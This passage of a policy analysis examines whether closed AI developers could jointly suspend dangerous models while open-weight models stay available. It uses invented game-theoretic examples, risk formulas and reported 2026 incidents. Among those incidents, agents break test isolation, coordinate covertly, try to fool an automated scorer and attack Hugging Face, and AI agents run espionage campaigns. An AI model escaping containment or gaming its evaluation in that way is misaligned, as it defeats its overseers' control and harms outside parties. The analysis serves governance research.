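A suspension under a reciprocal pledge would differ from the Fable case in ways that would mostly push more users to open models. In the Fable case, the government ordered one company to act and nearly every other closed model stayed available, so Fable's users could switch to GPT-5.5 or a Google model without considering an open one. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was harder to get because the government had asked OpenAI to limit it to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). If a pledge covered all the leading closed developers, a suspension would remove those alternatives too.

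Fable had also been on sale for only three days when it was withdrawn, so few companies can have built products that depended on it. Losing a model that customers had used for a year would disrupt them more. The older models that replaced Fable in June might also be unavailable in another suspension if they shared the fault that triggered it.

Open models have also improved since then, so a customer looking for a substitute in December 2026 had better options than one looking in June.

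Companies that suspend under a pledge could, however, limit their losses by giving notice, telling customers what would bring the model back and preparing a fallback in advance. Anthropic could do none of this in the few hours it had. Still, the lack of visible displacement in June is weak evidence about a joint suspension, since most of the customers a pledge would affect had no reason to leave closed models then.

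### What signing costs: a worked example

We can see how open models change the incentives with an example. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose two closed developers, A and B, each earn 100 units a month from their best model. A danger appears that affects both models, and a suspension would last one month. Each company's older models stay available. The table shows what happens to A's 100 units of business.

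| Where A's business goes | Only A suspends | Both suspend |
|---|---|---|
| A's older models | 40 | 40 |
| B's best model | 30 | 0 |
| Open models | 10 | 20 |
| Nowhere, because the use stops | 20 | 40 |

In this example, when B suspends too, 10 of the 30 units that would have gone to B go to open models instead, and the other 20 stop.

A loses 60 during the month in both cases, since it keeps only the 40 that moves to its older models. It loses more afterwards if customers don't come back. If half of the business that switched supplier stays away for another six months, and use that stopped returns at once, A loses a further 3 units (0.5 × 6) for each unit that switched.

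Suspending also benefits the companies, for example by avoiding an accident that would bring both of them lawsuits and new restrictions. Suppose this benefit is worth 150 to each company if both suspend and 75 to each if only one does. We can then calculate each company's gain or loss compared with neither suspending.

- If only A suspends, A gets 75 − 60 − 3 × (30 + 10) = −105.
- B then gains 30 during the month, 90 afterwards and the 75 from reduced danger, or 195 in total.
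- If both suspend, each gets 150 − 60 − 3 × 20 = 30.

| | B keeps running | B suspends |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps running | A 0, B 0 | A +195, B −105 |
| A suspends | A −105, B +195 | A +30, B +30 |

Without a pledge, neither company will suspend, because each does better by keeping its model on, whatever the other does. Both end up with 0, although both would have had 30 if they had both suspended. A reciprocal pledge rules out the outcomes in which only one company suspends, provided that each can check on the other. Each company then gets either 0 or 30, so both do better by signing.

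The pledge removes A's loss to B, but A's loss to open models doubles from 30 to 60 because some customers who would have chosen B now choose an open model. If open models did not exist and those customers had to wait, each company would gain 90 instead of 30 from the joint suspension.

Signing stops paying once enough customers leave for open models. If d is the share of A's business that goes to open models when both suspend, A gains

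150 − 60 − 300d

This is zero when d = 90/300, or 30%. Above that share, both companies would be better off leaving their models on, even if each trusted the other completely. The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the next table changes only one of them.

| Assumption | Displacement to open models at which signing stops paying |
|---|---|
| The example as described | 30% |
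| Customers who switch return twice as fast | 60% |
| Use that moves to open models is just as dangerous there | 20% |
| The pledge also covers all older models | 17% |
| The suspension lasts two months, for the same benefit | 10% |

The 60% in the second row is all the business that A's older models don't keep, so signing never leaves A worse off in that row. In the third row, the benefit shrinks in proportion to displacement. This may be too pessimistic, because open models might be worse at the dangerous task.

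The last two rows show why the wording of a pledge matters commercially. If the pledge covers older models too, A loses the 40 units those models would have kept, and some of their customers would also turn to open models. Displacement would therefore rise while the tolerable level of displacement fell. A longer suspension has the same two effects, since it costs more each month and gives customers more time to rebuild their systems around another model.

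The real values are unknown. Even the June case can't be used to estimate how long customers stay away after switching, because few can be shown to have switched. Open-weight tokens cost about a tenth of the average price on Vercel's gateway, so a company that found an open model good enough during a suspension would have a strong reason to keep using it. It might still return to the closed model for its quality or support.

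### Terms that depend on what others do

A pledge could protect its signatories by making their obligations depend on what outsiders do. OpenAI and Anthropic already have such terms in their safety policies. These policies show how a company might treat open models in a suspension pledge, though neither policy is one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model that reaches the "High" level in a risk category such as cybersecurity. When it published the framework, OpenAI said it might adjust these requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not substantially raise the overall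 risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

This version dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its model Astra came close to the critical level for cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company does not appear to have published the replacement yet, so it is unclear whether it will keep the clause.

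Running a copy of an open model would probably not trigger the clause, which concerns a release by a frontier developer. A hospital that runs a copy of a model published last year hasn't released anything, and neither the hospital nor a hobbyist who modifies a model at home is a frontier developer. But the original publication could trigger it. Moonshot is arguably a frontier developer, and since anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, an open-weight release will nearly always lack safeguards comparable to those of a closed one.

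It is harder to determine whether the open model is "high-risk". OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity requires a model to automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or to automate both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. K3's attack probably falls short of this because the network was weakly defended, and GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits probably do too because the model did not find the flaws itself. K3.1 Pro is a stronger candidate, if Moonshot's own results hold up. To know whether an open release met this condition, a drafter would need tests designed for it.

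Even a clear trigger would only permit OpenAI to weaken its safeguards. A similar clause in a suspension pledge would protect signatories from displacement, but the release of one powerful open model could then let all of them switch their systems back on. Any open developer could end the suspension this way, perhaps without intending to.

Anthropic's terms work in the opposite direction, requiring more of the company if others do more. Until February 2026, its policy committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what competitors did. Version 3.0 changed this, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect in July. It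 separates what the company will do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to unilaterally. Anthropic does commit to staying in line with the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic who pushed for the change, argues that the earlier policy was never as binding as it seemed. Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post accepts that losing a firmer promise would upset some people.

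Open models could prevent Anthropic's conditional commitment from taking effect. For models that could help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons, the policy recommends that a developer show that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights would make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. The developer of an open-weight model with that ability would struggle to show this, because anyone can download the weights. As long as such a developer counted as "relevant", Anthropic could not be confident that everyone was following the recommendations, though an open model below the threshold would not cause this problem.

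As with OpenAI's clause, the condition depends on what developers do and does not directly cover copies in other people's hands. A developer might stop publishing models, improve its safeguards and sincerely try to follow the recommendations while an earlier dangerous model continued to circulate. A suspension pledge would have to settle whether Anthropic should then count that developer as compliant. One option is to require only that each party stop every copy it controls. Signatories can meet this condition, but it leaves them exposed to the loss in the example above.

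When crossing a danger threshold has expensive consequences, a developer also has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that Anthropic cited this problem with its old policy as part of its case for the change. A suspension pledge would create the same incentive, and the prospect of losing customers to open models would strengthen it. A company that expected to lose a third of its customers this way would want very strong evidence before it agreed that its model was dangerous.

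### Signatories that have already published weights

Reciprocity depends on the parties being able to do roughly the same thing, but a company that has published a model's weights can suspend only the copies it hosts.

This makes its suspension worth less to the other signatories. Suppose DeepSeek joined a pledge and suspended its hosted service, which handled 22.6% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in June. Its customers could look for another host running the same weights and might notice little difference. DeepSeek would lose revenue, but most use of its models might continue. When Anthropic suspends a closed model, customers have to accept a different model or do without.

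The published model could also gain users from a suspension even if its developer fully complied. In the example above, 20 units of A's business moved to open models. If B had published one of those models earlier, some of A's customers would use B's technology while B kept every promise. B might earn nothing from them at first, since they could download the model free or pay another host. But they would be building their systems around B's model, which could make them easier for B to win as paying customers later.

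Both OpenAI and Chinese developers have this problem. OpenAI's best models are closed, but it has also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, so it could not keep a promise to suspend "all its models". It could promise to suspend every model it hosts, and its competitors would then have to decide whether they minded that gpt-oss stayed in use. They probably wouldn't mind much while it was far weaker than the suspended models.

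A closed developer can publish its weights at any time, but it then has the same limits as an open developer and can't make the released models closed again. A signatory that expected to suspend a model could therefore publish the weights first and keep its technology in use. A pledge that covered only hosted models would allow this unless it also restricted publication.

Signatories usually enforce a suspension pledge by threatening to restart their own models if another signatory breaks it. This threat doesn't work on someone in another country running a downloaded copy of an open model, who has made no promise and loses nothing when a signatory restarts. It could influence what an open developer publishes next, but the developer can't take back models it has already published.

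### Whether a slowdown would hand the market to others

The main argument that restraint by some developers would benefit others comes from Anthropic's policy. According to the policy, if one company paused to improve safety while others continued without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. The executives who protested against the Fable suspension made a related argument about countries, writing that it had "risked America's AI leadership". A shift by users to open models strengthens both arguments, because some of the developers that gained would not be bound by any pledge and, in many cases, would be outside the United States.

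Customers might leave during a long suspension. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, argued in a July analysis that businesses had reached a limit on what they would pay for better performance, since few were buying Fable despite its lead. He also found that the biggest spenders, on whom OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly depend for growth, were spending more on open models. Open-weight models also have advantages that would remain after the closed models came back. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that they are easier to customise and give companies more assurance that a supplier isn't using their data to train competing products.

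But Kharazian's figures also support the view that closed developers could show some restraint without serious losses. First-time buyers were still choosing American companies, and 96.4% of the firms on model-serving platforms in June also paid OpenAI, Anthropic or both. He thought the two companies could respond to cheap models with their better distribution, products and reputation for trustworthiness. Anthropic's share of businesses continued to rise after it was without its best model for 18 days, reaching 43.8% in August.

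OpenAI and Anthropic have also shown by their conduct that they think they can tolerate some slowing. Anthropic has delayed training, and Amodei has called for a slower pace. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. But customers kept the models they already had, so the companies risked falling behind without forcing anyone to find a substitute.

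The two views are easier to reconcile if we distinguish short suspensions from long ones. For two or three weeks, most customers could probably manage with older models, and rebuilding their systems would hardly be worth the effort. But open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so as a suspension approached that length, customers could switch to an open model close to the one they had lost. A pledge to suspend models briefly and keep older ones available could therefore hold even with strong open competition, while a pledge that might keep every closed model off for half a year would need either a much larger benefit or some way to limit the open alternatives.

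## Which dangers a partial suspension reduces

A suspension is partial if only closed developers suspend their models, because open models stay in use. The companies' losses are justified only if the suspension reduces danger enough, and an obvious objection is that it doesn't reduce danger at all.

### The futility argument

People often object to restrictions on AI on the ground that anyone can download a capable model. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who wrote that a US ban on open weights "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", while bad actors abroad downloaded the files anyway. Peng was writing about a ban on open models. His reasoning applies even more directly to a pledge that leaves open models alone:

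1. Open models comparable to the suspended ones keep running.
2. The danger depends on the least restrained model that people can get.
3. A suspension does not change what anyone else does.
4. Suspending closed models therefore achieves nothing.

Premise 1 is true in some cases. When the US government had Fable 5 withdrawn for helping to find software flaws, Anthropic found that an open model could reproduce the same exploit. But open models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, so when a danger first appears in the newest closed model, open models may not pose it for a while. The premise therefore has to be checked for each danger when it arises.

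Governments could also try to make premise 1 false. MacCarthy supports banning open models that fail a safety assessment. He argues that most people who want a banned model would have to go through a download site or a cloud company, and that US law can reach both. He compares such a ban to gun laws, which reduce harm even though some criminals ignore them. His argument is reasonable for casual users, but a ban would do little to stop someone who already has the model and the hardware to run it.

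The conclusion is also stronger than the premises justify, since they imply at most that the danger stays the same while the models are off. A developer could still use that time to repair its model, for example.

Premise 2 carries most of the argument, and it is true of some dangers and false of others.

### Weakest links and sums

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied how individual contributions combine into a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. He pointed out that sometimes only the smallest contribution matters, which he called the weakest-link rule, and sometimes only the largest, which he called the best-shot rule, whereas economists had usually assumed that contributions add up.

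In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian illustrates the three rules with the defence of a city. If the city has one wall whose strength depends on the builders' combined work, their contributions add up. If the enemy can attack wherever the wall is lowest, only the lowest point matters. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters. For two contributors with efforts x₁ and x₂, the rules are x₁ + x₂, min(x₁, x₂) and max(x₁, x₂).

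Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* uses the same distinction for goods that countries supply together. Anomaly's (2009) review, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, gives polio eradication as a weakest-link case, because the disease survives if any one country fails to eliminate it. Slowing climate change depends on the sum of countries' efforts, so it makes little difference if Monaco does nothing about its emissions.

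A danger from AI can depend on the sum of developers' restraint or on the minimum. Suppose three closed developers score 9, 9 and 8 for restraint on a scale from 0 to 10, and an open one scores 1. If the closed developers all move to 10, the sum rises from 27 to 31, but the minimum is still 1. The futility argument therefore holds only for dangers that depend on the minimum, because a partial suspension still reduces those that depend on the sum.

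Varian's model also shows how much effort each party should make in its own interest. Under the weakest-link rule, a party should match the other's effort, up to the most it would be willing to make, so it should make none if the other makes none. When efforts add up, a party should do more if the other does less. Unrestrained open models are therefore a reason for closed developers to give up on weakest-link dangers but to try harder on dangers that depend on the sum of efforts.

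Hirshleifer found that people neglect a public good less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are added together, because nobody can leave the work to others. This result does not help with downloaded models. It assumes that the weakest contributor can do more, but the developer of a published model cannot restrain copies that other people hold.

Few real dangers follow one rule exactly. Cornes (2007) analyses "weaker-link" goods, for which smaller contributions matter most but larger ones still have some effect. Many dangers from AI are probably of this kind.

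### A fault in one model

Suspension works best when the danger comes from a fault in one model. If a closed model encourages self-harm, as one version of GPT-4o did, and the alternatives don't, switching it off removes the danger even if other equally capable models keep running.

A partial suspension reduces the danger from a fault only if the fault is unique to the suspended model, which is hard to know at first. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reached outside systems during tests that should have contained them. MacCarthy notes that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's site. If several developers' training methods produce the same fault, users who leave one model may switch to another that has it.

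A developer should therefore test the likely substitutes, including open-weight ones, before it relies on a suspension. Other organizations may not have tested them yet. According to MacCarthy, the US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open-weight models, although the British and American institutes jointly tested K3's hacking ability.

### Misuse by anyone with a capable model

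The futility argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose among models and will tend to pick one that is capable enough and doesn't refuse.

Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes an espionage campaign that the security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026. A group linked to China used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. A person picked the targets and set the goals, and a language model decided which commands to run. The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek's model, so a suspension by the American developers of closed models would have left most of the operation intact.

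It is less clear how much damage the group did. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine organisations. But the company also told reporters that the group had compromised about 140, including some intrusions in which it had only moderate confidence, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

The group used ARTEX, a program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides the work among several agents. The FBI reported in a November alert that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' ARTEX systems. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports the bureau's explanation that DeepSeek's smaller models were capable and cheap, and had no observable guardrails against requests presented as security testing. This is an example of premise 2, though the attackers also cared about price and ability.

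ARTEX had been published for anyone to copy. Its developer took it down on 8 October because of the abuse, but the espionage group began using it on 17 October.

However, a suspension might have affected part of the campaign. The agents also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike could not identify. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that the group may have paid for subscriptions to other advanced models and run some models on its own machines. If the second model was closed, a joint suspension would have removed it. The attackers could then have moved that work to DeepSeek, perhaps with worse results. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* says that ARTEX's documentation suggests it can also connect to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so it is easy to switch between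 those models and DeepSeek.

Some attackers do want access to hosted models. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon found a large-scale operation, also run with ARTEX, that stole credentials for AI services and used them for further thefts. Credentials for a suspended model would be useless until the model returned. Misuse is therefore closer to a weaker-link danger than a weakest-link one. Suspending closed models would barely affect attacks that open models can already carry out, but it could prevent or delay attacks that need a better model.

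### Harm that grows with the number of agents

Some dangers grow with the number of agents running, so each agent that stops reduces them. The best-documented case happened inside a closed developer.

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published by the evaluation organisation METR. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

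Having many agents mattered in at least two ways. The agents divided up the work, and one sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some also ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances but gave the others information. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. Participation also spread quickly. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in.

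By the morning of 12 July, many of the runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. This is the closest thing to evidence about switching off such a group. But the investigators don't know why so many runs ended together, and they think the agents' lack of useful results also contributed to the fall.

The futility argument fails here because DeepSeek's users could not have replaced those agents. OpenAI was testing its own models and had no reason to move the tests to an open one. Wijk and colleagues describe one of the models involved as a highly persistent internal model, and nobody outside the company could download it.

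Even if some work moves to open models, it may be less dangerous when it is spread among many hosts. The number of possible pairs of agents is a crude measure of how much they could cooperate. One group of 1,200 agents contains 719,400 pairs, while twelve separate groups of 100 contain 59,400, or about 8% as many. The OpenAI agents found each other through a shared software store, which agents on unconnected machines would not have.

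Anyone with enough hardware could still run a large group of agents on an open model. The espionage campaign used several agents that shared a record of what they learned. According to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026), CrowdStrike expects such tools to let small teams attack many targets at once. But the campaign's agents had a human operator, while OpenAI's agents organised themselves without anyone asking them to.

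No customer was using these agents, so a pledge to suspend only public services would have let them continue. A pledge meant to address this danger has to cover a developer's own tests and research.

### Dependence on AI services

Society's growing dependence on AI differs from other dangers because a suspension can cause the harm people fear. If hospitals, banks and software companies can't work without a model, switching it off hurts them at once.

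Open models make this less severe. In July 2026, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, signed a letter defending open weights. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the letter's claim that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". The signatories have commercial reasons to say so, but they are right that a firm with a working copy on its own servers can continue when a supplier stops.

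A partial suspension reduces organisations' dependence on the same few suppliers if they move to many separately run open models. It reduces dependence on AI itself only where use stops altogether, because a customer who moves to an open model is as dependent as before. Even then, a few weeks is too short for people to relearn much of how to work without AI.

A short suspension announced well in advance could also serve as a drill that shows customers which of their systems fail without a particular model. Customers could then prepare a substitute before a longer or less orderly interruption. The Fable suspension came too suddenly to serve as a drill.

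### When suspension lowers total risk

A simple formula gives the condition under which a suspension reduces danger. Let U be the amount of use the closed model has before the suspension, and r_c the expected harm per unit of that use. Let d be the displacement to open models, and r_o the expected harm per unit of use there. Let B be the harm from people who were already using open models.

Before the suspension, total risk is B + U·r_c. During the suspension, it is B + d·U·r_o. The background harm B is the same in both, so suspension lowers total risk when d·r_o is less than r_c, or

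d < r_c / r_o

No more than 100% of a suspended closed model's use can move to open models. If open models are no more dangerous per unit of use, the suspension reduces risk unless all the use moves and is just as dangerous there. It can increase risk only if the use that moves becomes more dangerous. The futility argument is exactly right only if this added risk equals the risk removed by the use that stops.

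In a first example with invented numbers, a developer runs 10,000 agents, each with a 4 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious incident in a month, so we expect four incidents. The developer suspends them, and 20% of the work moves to open models whose agents are half as likely to cause an incident. The expected number falls to 2,000 × 2/10,000 = 0.4, a reduction of 90%. The ratio r_c/r_o is 2, so no amount of displacement could make the suspension harmful. With 20% displacement, the suspension would help as long as the open agents were less than five times as dangerous as the closed ones.

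A partial suspension can increase successful misuse. Suppose a closed model handles 1,000 units of use, ten of them malicious. Its filters stop eight of the ten attacks, and two succeed. During a suspension, nine of the ten malicious units move to an open model, along with 198 of the 990 ordinary ones. The open model has no filters but is less capable, so 60% of the nine attacks succeed, or about five, compared with two before the suspension.

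| | Closed model running | Closed model suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 990 on the closed model | 198 on open models |
| Malicious use | 10 on the closed model | 9 on open models |
| Expected successful attacks | 2 | 5.4 |

Of every 1,000 units of use, 207 (20.7%) move elsewhere when the closed model is suspended. The risk per unit is 0.2% on the closed model and 2.6% (5.4/207) for the use that moves. The suspension increases total risk if the share of use that moves is greater than the ratio of the first risk to the second, which is about 7.7%. The actual share, 20.7%, is well above that, so the suspension makes things worse.

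In this example, r_o has to be measured for the use that moves to open models. That use is more dangerous than average because attackers switch more readily than other people. If attackers also account for 1% of open models' normal use, the average risk there is only 0.6% per unit. Using that average for r_o would give a ratio of 33%, and we would wrongly conclude that suspension helps.

The example is probably too pessimistic about informed attackers. Someone who would succeed more often with an open model has good reason to use one already, and the FBI's findings suggest that many do. Attackers who still use a closed model presumably get something from it that open models don't offer, so losing it should make their attacks less successful. In practice, a suspension may change the amount of misuse very little. If 98 of every 100 successful attacks already use open models, even a perfect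 suspension of closed models would prevent only two.

Risk could also rise among people who mean no harm. A user who asks an unfiltered model for medical advice might get a dangerous answer that the closed model would have withheld. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that open models are not inherently more dangerous than closed ones, and that AI's risks should be judged without singling out one type. If that is true of the use in question, r_o is no greater than r_c and the formula favours suspension. Determining the ratio requires measurements, which nobody seems to have published for either kind of use.

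The formula simplifies in several ways. It treats harm as proportional to use, although 1,200 cooperating agents can do things that no number of isolated ones could. Customers may also move to older closed models, and the formula would need a separate share and risk level for each alternative. It covers only the period of the suspension, so it omits users who stay with an open model afterwards. It averages rare disasters with common small harms, which companies may not want to treat as interchangeable. It also assumes that everyone else behaves as before, which is premise 3 of the futility argument.

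### Whether others respond

Economic theory gives some reason to doubt premise 3. Varian considers the case where one party acts first and the other can see what it did. Under the weakest-link rule, the second party matches the first up to the most it is willing to do, so both make as much effort as the less committed party will accept. When contributions add up, the second party may do less because the first has already contributed, and the total is never higher than if both had acted at once.

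*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory with participants who also chose in turn. As predicted, participants left the work to others least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

If AI developers behave similarly, a company that suspends first might persuade others to follow when the danger depends on the weakest contributor. When the danger depends on everyone's combined contributions, its rivals might do less instead, which is another reason for a reciprocal pledge. In both cases, only developers can respond, by changing their services and their next releases.

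Recent events in China show that open developers do change what they publish. The journalists Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their new models, and that Alibaba had announced its latest flagship without releasing the weights. China's commerce ministry had proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The companies were not responding to a competitor's suspension of its systems.

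The changes may also be smaller than they sound. Removing some cybersecurity material from K3.1 Pro's training limited how much its hacking ability improved, but the model still did much better than K3 on Moonshot's own hacking test.

A suspension might influence governments in the same direction, because a company's warning that its model is dangerous is harder to dismiss as publicity when the company switches the model off and gives up the revenue. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. If a developer had suspended a popular model in response, far more people would have noticed the attack.

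The warning that a suspension gives can also be mistaken or badly timed. If a company suspends a model for something that an open model can do equally well, customers may take the next warning less seriously. Attackers could also learn from an overly precise description of the danger which ability to look for in open models.

The Fable case showed that a company can withdraw a leading model within hours and restore it later, which makes a future suspension easier to imagine. But it also alarmed supporters of open models. Willison thinks the letter from 235 companies is an attempt to prevent limits on open weights, and he considers it a reasonable precaution after what happened to Fable. A suspension could therefore make governments more willing to restrict open models and companies more willing to resist.

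A partial agreement can change what outsiders do. Anomaly explains that once enough countries had joined the Montreal Protocol on ozone, it imposed trade sanctions on those that stayed out. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change covered only 38 wealthy countries and left more than 150 others free to benefit without cutting emissions. A pledge among a few closed developers would resemble Kyoto unless it gave others a reason to join. Anomaly adds that ozone-damaging chemicals were easier to give up because they had cheap and effective substitutes. AI customers also have cheap substitutes in open models, but an open model may carry the same danger as the closed model it replaces.

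### Time for repair

Even if nobody else responds, a developer can use a suspension to find and fix the problem. Anthropic restored Fable with a new filter after about 18 days. A dangerous tendency in the model itself may take longer to understand. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Investigators would have to find out whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedy would work.

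If open models need at least four months to match the suspended model's abilities, its developer might finish repairs before the danger appears elsewhere. It could also tell developers of open models what went wrong, so that they could avoid the same mistake in models they hadn't yet published. If a comparable open model is already available, repairing the closed one protects only the people who return to it.

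The developer may need to keep using the suspended model during the repair. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They estimate using about $400,000 of computing credits in six days. They could not question the internal model that had played the largest part, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. A pledge that shut off all access would have made the investigation even harder. A pledge could instead let vetted staff run the model in isolation, provided the isolation was better than it had been in July.

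A suspension can come too late to stop the incident that prompts it. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and was over by 13 July. A pledge that gave its signatories a week to decide would not have stopped that attack, though it might have prevented the next one.

### What defenders lose

The strongest practical objection to a partial suspension is that it takes the best tools from defenders of computer systems and leaves attackers with open models. Defenders can use open models too, as Hugging Face did in July, but those who had been using the best closed models would immediately lose an advantage of four to seven months.

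The three rules explain why this is a real drawback. Attackers need only one capable model that doesn't refuse, so misuse depends mostly on the weakest restraint. Finding an unknown flaw is closer to a best-shot good, because once one defender finds and fixes it, everyone who installs the fix is safer. A partial suspension removes the most capable models and leaves the least restrained ones running, so for this kind of danger it can weaken defense without reducing misuse much.

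Defenders also have little time to respond. CrowdStrike (2026) looked at attacks on flaws with a published working demonstration and found that 88% of those it saw in the first half of the year took place within 48 hours of publication. A suspension as long as Fable's would span nine such periods. CrowdStrike's researchers think the best AI models are increasing the number of flaws that people disclose, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*. If so, a suspension could slow both the discovery and the repair of flaws, which would give defenders fewer emergencies but leave more flaws for attackers to find first.

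We can add defence to the risk formula by subtracting the harm that each unit of use prevents. Suppose 1,000 units of use of a closed model cause 4 units of harm and prevent 3, for a net harm of 1. If 30% of that use moves to open models during a suspension, and 1,000 units of their use cause 4 units of harm and prevent 2, the net harm is 0.3 × (4 − 2) = 0.6, so the suspension helps slightly. But if the closed model had been preventing 5 units of harm, it would have reduced harm by 1 overall, and suspending it would increase net harm by 1.6.

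A suspension can exempt defenders. Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations for defensive work, and the government let some US organisations regain access to Mythos 5 before Fable returned to the public. An exemption makes sense when the danger is misuse, because the developer can check who is using the model, but less so when the model itself is at fault. A security company whose agents tend to attack outside systems takes the same risk as any other customer, and its agents may have better tools and access to more sensitive networks.

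## Who can stop a copy that is already running

If closed developers suspend their models, open models stay in use, but nearly every running copy has someone who could switch it off. A pledge could therefore extend to open models if the people who run them joined it, or if a law bound them to it.

Control over a copy means the practical ability to stop it, for example by ending the program or cutting off the server. A party can have this control without having made the model, owning the rights to it or being legally responsible for what it does. Suppose a hospital rents servers from Amazon and runs Meta's Llama on them. Meta trained the model and holds whatever rights exist in it, but it has no connection to those servers. The hospital can stop the copy at any moment. Amazon can too, although it might have to cut off everything else the hospital runs there. The hospital probably also bears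 much of the legal responsibility. According to *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, an organisation that runs an open model itself takes on the security, monitoring and legal compliance that a hosting company might otherwise help with.

Meta might want this copy stopped, and might have a legal right to demand it, but the hospital or Amazon would have to shut it down.

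### Where copies are and who can stop them

A copy running on the developer's own service is the simplest to stop, because one company can stop it for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The company can also cut off only some users. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts after it found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

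Other companies also sell access to open models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes managed hosting, where a company runs a model for its customers, from self-hosting, where users run it on their own or rented machines. A managed host knows which models it offers and can promise to stop offering one. Its contracts would need to allow this, since some customers will have paid for guaranteed service.

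A cloud company that only rents out servers is less able to stop a running copy because it doesn't normally look at what its customers run. It could forbid suspended models in its terms and act on reports of violations. To promise more, it would have to inspect customers' machines, and customers with confidential data would object.

Download sites control the files they store but not the copies people have already downloaded. A site can promise to stop offering a model and can block exact duplicates by comparing a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file, but changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports thousands of versions of advanced open models on Hugging Face from which somebody had deliberately removed the safety training, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss. The site would need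 a rule for which modified versions a suspension covers.

A company with a model on its own servers can promise to stop its copies, but it may not know which model it has. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia, which warn that someone may have altered or repackaged an open model before a company obtains it. They recommend checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file matches the one the developer published. A company that skipped this check might not realise that a suspension notice applied to its model.

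Only the owner of a home machine can stop a copy running on it. The makers of popular programs for running models could issue an update that blocks a suspended model, but users could keep the old version. If the program's code is public, someone could also publish a version without the block.

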